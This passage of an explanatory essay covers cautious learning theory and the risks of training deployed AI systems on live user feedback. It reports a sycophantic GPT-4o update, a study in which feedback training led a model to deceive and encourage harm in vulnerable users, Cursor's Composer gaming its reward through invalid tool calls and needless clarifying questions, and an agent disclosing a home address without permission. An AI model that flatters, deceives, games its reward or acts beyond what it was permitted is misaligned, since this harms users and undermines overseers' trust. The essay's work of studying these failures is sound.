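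The regret inside the region grows as T^((n+1)/(n+2)) over T rounds in n dimensions, ignoring constants and logarithms. Reducing the average loss to 0.1 points per round therefore takes about 10^(n+2) rounds, which is 1,000 for one dimension and a trillion for ten. Outside the region, the learner also loses up to 1 point whenever it holds back from an action that would have gone well.

In one-dimensional simulations, caution made a large difference only when very unfamiliar situations were common and acting in them was harmful. Under those conditions, a standard learner did very badly, while a cautious one learned where to act. When such situations were rare, or acting was always beneficial, the standard learner also did well.

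### Considering the worst plausible world

Other proposals give the learner a list of hypotheses about how the world works, and the learner updates their probabilities using Bayes' rule. Kosoy's learner can hand any decision to an advisor. The advisor must never enter a trap and must take the best action with at least some small probability, but can otherwise be mediocre. If every action were safe, even an advisor who chose at random would be good enough.

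As in Thompson sampling, the learner draws a hypothesis and follows the best plan under it for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action in the same situation. If even one remaining hypothesis rules this out, the learner lets the advisor choose instead. A sound advisor never enters a trap, so any action it might take is safe, and the learner can pick the best of these actions more often than the advisor does.

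If the learner plans about 10,000 rounds ahead, the bounds allow a loss of about 1,000 points and about ten handovers, ignoring constants, but these grow quickly with the number of hypotheses. With ten hypotheses, two actions and an advisor who chooses the best action a tenth of the time, the bound on the loss is uninformative until the learner plans at least 27 million rounds ahead.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, allow an infinite list of hypotheses. Their learner considers just enough of the most likely ones to cover a chosen share β of its belief, such as 95%. It then picks the plan with the best worst-case result across those hypotheses. It tends to defer to a mentor when the mentor might do much better than this worst case, and always defers when every plan could turn out worthless.

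In the long run, this learner does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it asks the mentor approaches zero. If β is close enough to 1, the learner is also unlikely ever to cause something that has never happened before, unless the mentor chooses the action, and this doesn't require anyone to list the dangerous events in advance.

For each such event, the proof uses a hypothetical world that behaves exactly like the real one until the event happens, after which every reward is zero. Suppose the event is a private letter going to the user's brother, which has never happened. All the evidence so far fits both worlds equally well, so the learner can't rule out the hypothetical one. If β is high enough, the learner keeps that world among the hypotheses it considers, and the worst-case reward for forwarding the letter is zero. The learner therefore does something else or asks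 the mentor.

The required β may be extreme. The chance of failure is at most

(1 − β) / (c · w),

where w is the initial probability of the true world and c is the twin's initial probability relative to it. If w is 1% and c is 0.1%, keeping the chance of failure to 1% takes a β of 99.99999%. The same reasoning also makes the learner wary of harmless novelties, such as the first bunch of flowers it might send. Cohen and Hutter's method is too demanding to compute except with very simple sets of hypotheses, and it has no bound on how long the learner takes to match the mentor.

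Both proposals assume that the true world is on the list. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents a learner for cases where the true world may be missing. An infra-Bayesian learner considers some possibilities without assigning them probabilities, and evaluates each action by how it would turn out in the worst of them. This learner had lower worst-case regret than standard ones, but so far it handles only simple problems in which actions don't change later situations.

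### How many losses are permanent

These papers motivate their theorems with car crashes and surgical errors, but none measures how often ordinary users suffer permanent losses. The meaning of "irreversible" also varies. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) uses it for situations from which a robot can't recover without outside help, such as when it has pushed an object off a table, which a person can undo by picking the object up.

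Many household mistakes can be undone with some time and money. For example, the user can return a parcel or book another appointment. Other mistakes are permanent, such as letting the user's brother read a medical letter or serving the user a bad coffee. The coffee does little harm, though, and permanence matters only when the harm is serious.

If serious permanent losses are rare, preventing them may take few questions. For example, if one request in a thousand could cause such a loss, an assistant that recognised these requests would need to ask only ten extra questions in 10,000 requests. A language model may already know whether an action can be undone, because that depends mostly on the world rather than on the user. How much a particular user would mind is harder to predict, so it makes sense for the assistant to ask before any permanent action that some users would find serious. It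 could still cause a loss through an action whose permanent effects it doesn't foresee.

### A mentor who is wrong or away

A guarantee measured against a mentor ensures only as much safety as the mentor provides, and the mentor's own small risks add up over many rounds. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid a use of AI if no sufficiently safe mentor exists for it.

The Bayesian methods are vulnerable to a single mistake by the advisor or mentor. If Kosoy's advisor takes a ruinous action once and happens to escape the consequences, the learner may conclude that the action is safe. In Cohen and Hutter's method, a mentor's mistake sets a precedent, and the theorem no longer rules out the learner repeating it. Cohen and Hutter also point out that a mentor who would never cause a disaster might still fail to recognise one in somebody else's plan. A household assistant may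 therefore do better to ask "What would you do with this letter?" than "May I forward it?"

*Bayesian Decision Making observing an Expert* (Jarne Ornia, Dyer and colleagues, 2025) proposes ways for a learner to work out when to trust an expert, in a setting where it can also learn from its own trials. But a learner can't safely use trials to check an expert's advice about a fatal action.

A learner can even surpass a failing expert when mistakes do no lasting harm. In *Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an expert that ignored how slippery the ice was never made it across a simulated frozen lake. A learner that could depart from the expert's route got across in 98.5% of attempts. It could discover the holes by falling into them, because a fall only ended the attempt.

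A poor safeguard can also be worse than none. *SafeExplorer* (2026) trained simulated walking robots with a recovery policy that took over when they were about to fall. With its worst recovery policies, one robot fell about three times as often as with ordinary trial and error, and it failed to learn its task.

When the mentor is away, the assistant can wait for them to return if waiting does no harm. If it can neither ask nor wait, as with the hospital message, none of these guarantees applies. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues would like future learners to learn from experiences that are bad but not catastrophic, as a person becomes more careful about food after food poisoning. The stolen candy was meant to teach the robot in this way to leave more valuable things alone. Their theorems don't cover this kind of learning, because their learner gets feedback only when it asks.

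## When deployed AI systems learn from live users

Most of the theory concerns one learner and one user, whose feedback reflects what they want, with some random noise. Commercial systems serve millions of people, and companies choose when a system learns and from which signals. A company can retrain a shared model on many users' feedback. It can also leave the model unchanged and keep a memory for each user, as PAHF does, or let the model adapt within one conversation, using only what the user has said so far.

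Suppose an assistant wrongly infers that people like having their letters forwarded to relatives. If the error lasts only for one conversation, the user can correct it in a sentence, and otherwise it disappears when the conversation ends. If the assistant saves the error as a note about the user, it can affect every later task for that person. The note takes seconds to delete, but someone has to find it first. If a shared model learns the error, it can affect anyone the model serves, and no user can remove it. If it leads to a mistake for one in a thousand of 500 million users, it affects half a million people, and the mistakes continue until the company notices and replaces the model.

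When users share one model, releasing a new version is a kind of exploration, because the company learns how people react only after many of them have received it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's weekly users at about 500 million.

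OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their replies with several reward signals and making high-scoring replies more likely. The signals cover things like correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. This update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and the use of fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs data probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. The model's memory of a user also made it worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

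The offline tests generally looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

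The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this problem because its measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had probably contributed to it. Someone who gets enthusiastic support for a rash plan may press thumbs-up today and regret the plan next month.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. By Sunday it had realised that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The first people to get the update therefore used it for about three days before any fix and nearly five days before it was completely gone.

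For a user who took bad advice and regretted it, the advice was an early mistake, because the model gave it before anyone had corrected its learned reward. But the failure also looks like misspecification, because waiting for more thumbs-up on flattery would have made the model more flattering instead of correcting the reward.

That is a practical sign of misspecification, although the cause differs from the earlier examples. In those, no setting of the weights could match the user's standard. GPT-4o could evidently be more balanced, since its previous version was. The mismatch was in the feedback, which measured immediate approval rather than what people would want on reflection. In its first account, OpenAI similarly blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company had deployed a model whose goals clearly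 differed from the ones it wanted. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discourage sycophancy.

So the episode was both, but misspecification is the more important part, because it explains why the system could not have corrected itself.

Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when the A/B results look good. It also planned an extra test phase for volunteers before some releases. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it said it would announce even subtle changes in future.

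### Harm aimed at the users who reward it

Five months before this episode, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) showed in simulation that training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can have much worse results. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by language models, and the researchers then trained it to produce more conversations like those rated up and fewer like those rated down. They used about 128,000 opening prompts in four kinds of situation.

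| Situation | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversations | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the user |
| Booking a trip with a tool that fails | Hearing nothing about the failure | To claim success, or to cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful for the first time | A pleasant experience after doing it | To leave out the drawbacks |
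| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The model behaved almost entirely acceptably at first, apart from some of the advice, but learned the harmful behaviour within a few rounds. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful.

In these runs, every user's feedback rewarded harm. This is realistic for the failed booking, because no user can see the tool's error, but not for therapy-style conversations, in which many people would object to encouragement of a drug habit. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population in which only some users rewarded harmful encouragement. These users' background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot. When they made up 2% of the population, the model still learned to give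 them harmful encouragement and everyone else appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of weakening at smaller shares. It also persisted when the descriptions did not indicate that these users were gullible.

The household assistant generalised over attributes of actions, such as whether they cost money. This model also generalised over attributes of users, which let it get a thumbs-up from both groups. It improved throughout, as measured by the reward it was trained on.

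An average can hide this kind of harm. Suppose an update helps 98 of 100 users by 1 point each and harms the other two by 40 points each. The average gain is 0.18 points, so the update looks like an improvement. If the company counts thumbs-up ratings instead, the update looks even better, because the two harmed users also gave it a thumbs-up.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change, even when every user in training rewarded harm. When only 2% of users did, the tests found no difference from the original model. Benchmarks contain few of the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour, so they mostly measure how the model treats users who don't give those cues.

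Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, with disappointing results. They first mixed in standard safety examples, which made up as much as 75% of the training data. In therapy-style conversations this barely reduced the harm, but it improved the benchmark scores, so a developer might have thought it had worked. They also had another language model remove conversations it judged harmful before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about the booking and learned to steer users away from making one, which is harder to detect.

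Reading the model's reasoning would not have been a reliable check. When the researchers let a trained model reason in private before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

The study's main weakness is that it had no real users. The researchers decided what the simulated users would reward, and they describe the setup for advice on harmful actions as unrealistic. They argue that the result still matters if a small minority of real people sometimes reward harmful replies, which is plausible. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues, published at about the same time, in which training on feedback from real evaluators led models to mislead those evaluators about whether answers were correct. The GPT-4o episode provides evidence from a real product that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can push a model towards pleasing people, but OpenAI did not report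 that the model singled out particular users.

### Retraining every few hours

Most companies release a new model every few months, but Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrains some of its models much more often. Its Tab model, which suggests the next edit as a programmer types, handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor uses programmers' acceptances and rejections of these suggestions to train new versions throughout the day.

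In March 2026 Cursor extended the approach to Composer, an agent that edits code on request. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects users' reactions to the current version, converts them into rewards and adjusts the model. It then runs tests and releases the new version if nothing has become significantly worse. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

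Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores without doing better work. It uses tools to read files and run commands, and Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures then didn't count. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad examples.

In the other case, Composer learned to ask a clarifying question whenever an edit looked risky. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so it could not lose points for code it had not written. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward made it worthwhile to stop asking and start editing. The rate of edits fell steeply until the company noticed and changed the reward. The Minecraft assistant that learned to build almost nothing had a similar problem. A high rate of questions is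 therefore weak evidence that a system is protecting the user's interests, since asking may only be a way to avoid losing reward.

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that gaming the reward is a bigger risk in live training than in simulation, but argue that it is also harder for a model to do undetected. A simulated benchmark just records a higher score, whereas people who need working code will complain. They treat each attempt as a bug report that helps them improve the training. This works well if, as they note, the reward captures what users want. Programmers often find out within minutes whether code runs, but a user who likes being flattered may never complain about flattery.

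A five-hour cycle also lets Cursor replace a bad version quickly, and a programmer can usually undo a bad edit. But a subtle bug could stay in the code long after Cursor has replaced the version that wrote it. Feedback will probably become slower, because people now typically respond within an hour of a suggested edit, and Cursor expects future agents to work alone for several hours before anyone looks at the result.

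The company is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which would confine some mistakes to a single customer. But the experiments of Williams and colleagues suggest that the more closely a model adapts to particular people, the harder it is for a general test to reveal how it treats them.

### Agents that use people's accounts

The products closest to the household assistant are the personal agents that went on sale in the autumn of 2026. Meta launched Muse for adults on 8 September (ABC News, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, 2026), and OpenAI launched Dots three weeks later. Both can work through a user's email and other connected accounts. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, a dot starts with what ChatGPT already remembers about the user and then learns how that person likes to work. It therefore relies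 at least partly on a memory for each user.

Meta's Muse has already made a mistake much like forwarding the medical letter. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* reports that Muse gave a user's home address to somebody on Facebook Marketplace without permission and invited that person there. Even if Meta changes how Muse behaves, that person will still have the address.

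The companies try to prevent such mistakes mainly by restricting what an agent may do without approval. When a dot does background research that nobody asked for, it has only read-only tools, so it cannot send a message or change anything in a connected app, which is similar to starting from known-safe actions. Any follow-up action must pass a separate check, and purchases need the user's approval. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes how users can set their own rules for what a dot may do. Schenck's *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (2026) reports that Muse likewise proceeds with a task only after authorisation, and that a second agent called Sentinel watches for actions the user has not approved.

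Other agents differ in what they may do without approval. Mistral's *Safety and approvals* describes an agent that asks before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside system. In OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, actions that change something need human approval by default, but whoever sets up the agent can relax this requirement. xAI's *Approvals, security, and privacy* recommends that users state in each request what the agent may do and where it must stop, which works only for limits the user thinks of.

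OpenAI's 2025 web-browsing agent, Operator, had safeguards that depended on the risk of the task. It asked for confirmation before completing a transaction, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and refused the riskiest tasks.

Requiring approval also protects against confidently wrong agents, because a fixed rule triggers the request however certain the agent is. But this protection depends on users reading what they approve, and someone who confirms forty harmless drafts a day may not look closely at the forty-first. Companies also face commercial pressure to ask less often. When OpenAI introduced a digital wallet for Dots in November, users had to review each purchase and approve it with a check such as a fingerprint, but the company expects them to delegate more over time (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make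 purchases*).

The user has fewer options after the action. Pausing a dot stops further work but does not unsend an email it has already sent. Whether a purchase or booking can be undone depends largely on the shop or airline.

Both companies also released their agents in stages. Meta reportedly used a waitlist and invite codes for a closed test of Muse (Gangwar, 2026, *Meta wants you to trust its Muse AI with your calendar*), then opened it to users in the United States. OpenAI first offered Dots to subscribers on more expensive plans, then added the Plus plan in December. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Ortiz (2026, *Dots opens up*) that Dots needed a lot of computing power and that a limited release would help the company and its users learn how people use them.

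A staged release limits the number of people affected by a common mistake, but it can miss a rare one. If a mistake affects one user in 100,000 each week, it has about a 10% chance of appearing in a one-week trial with 10,000 users. Among 500 million users, it would affect about 5,000 people a week.

### Who bears the cost of learning

Early users of a system suffer mistakes that later users avoid. One defence is that someone has to go first for the system to improve, and that today's early users benefit from mistakes others suffered with previous versions. Private testing is not a full substitute. OpenAI concluded from the GPT-4o episode that its tests would never catch everything and that real use helps reveal subtle problems. Many early users also want the new product and accept that it will have faults.

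One objection to learning from live users is that the benefits and the harm go to different people. If an assistant gives a user's address to a stranger, a better assistant next year does not compensate that user, while the company profits from what it learned. This matters little when the assistant buys the wrong milk, because the harm is small and early users soon get better service themselves. The case for learning from live mistakes is much weaker when the harm is serious and permanent.

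Early mistakes can also fall unevenly on groups of users. Suppose a shared model has to make 100 mistakes to learn what a group wants, whatever the group's size. If a service has 950 users of one kind and 50 of another, members of the larger group experience an average of about 0.1 mistakes each, and members of the smaller group experience two. Learning shared attributes can reduce this gap, since in Kang's model one person's strong tastes improve the service for others. But population priors can widen it, because their errors repeatedly affect people who differ from the majority. Williams and colleagues also found that the people their model harmed were the ones who approved of the harm, so a company that waits for complaints would hear least from the users who most needed protection.

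A test phase with volunteers comes closest to real consent, but people who sign up to try an unfinished chatbot may be more confident and less dependent on it than other users. Even if the volunteers were typical, a trial with 50 of them would have a 36% chance of including nobody from a vulnerable group that makes up 2% of users.

Telling users that a model has changed requires less of them than asking for their consent, and it would have been easy to do in April 2025. Someone who knew that ChatGPT had just changed might have been more sceptical when it praised their plan to quit their job. People who know they have a new version may judge it differently, which makes an A/B test harder to interpret, but that seems a minor drawback when the change affects how a chatbot gives personal advice.

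In the European Union, Muse users decide separately which accounts the agent can read, whether Meta may use their conversations to improve its models, and whether to approve a particular email or purchase, according to GeekRadar's *Meta’s Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls for access* (2026). Even with these privacy settings, a user who refuses to contribute conversations can still receive a model that has learned something false from other people's. Sometimes an administrator makes the choice instead of the user. OpenAI made Dots available by default in eligible company, university and healthcare workspaces from 18 November 2026 unless an administrator opted out.

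Testing an agent with live users can also harm people who don't use it. After employees raised privacy concerns, Meta ended an internal experiment in which human contractors handled phone calls for Muse. TechSpot reports that one contractor made a racist remark during a call. A user's agreement to try an unfinished assistant does not amount to consent from the person who answers the phone.
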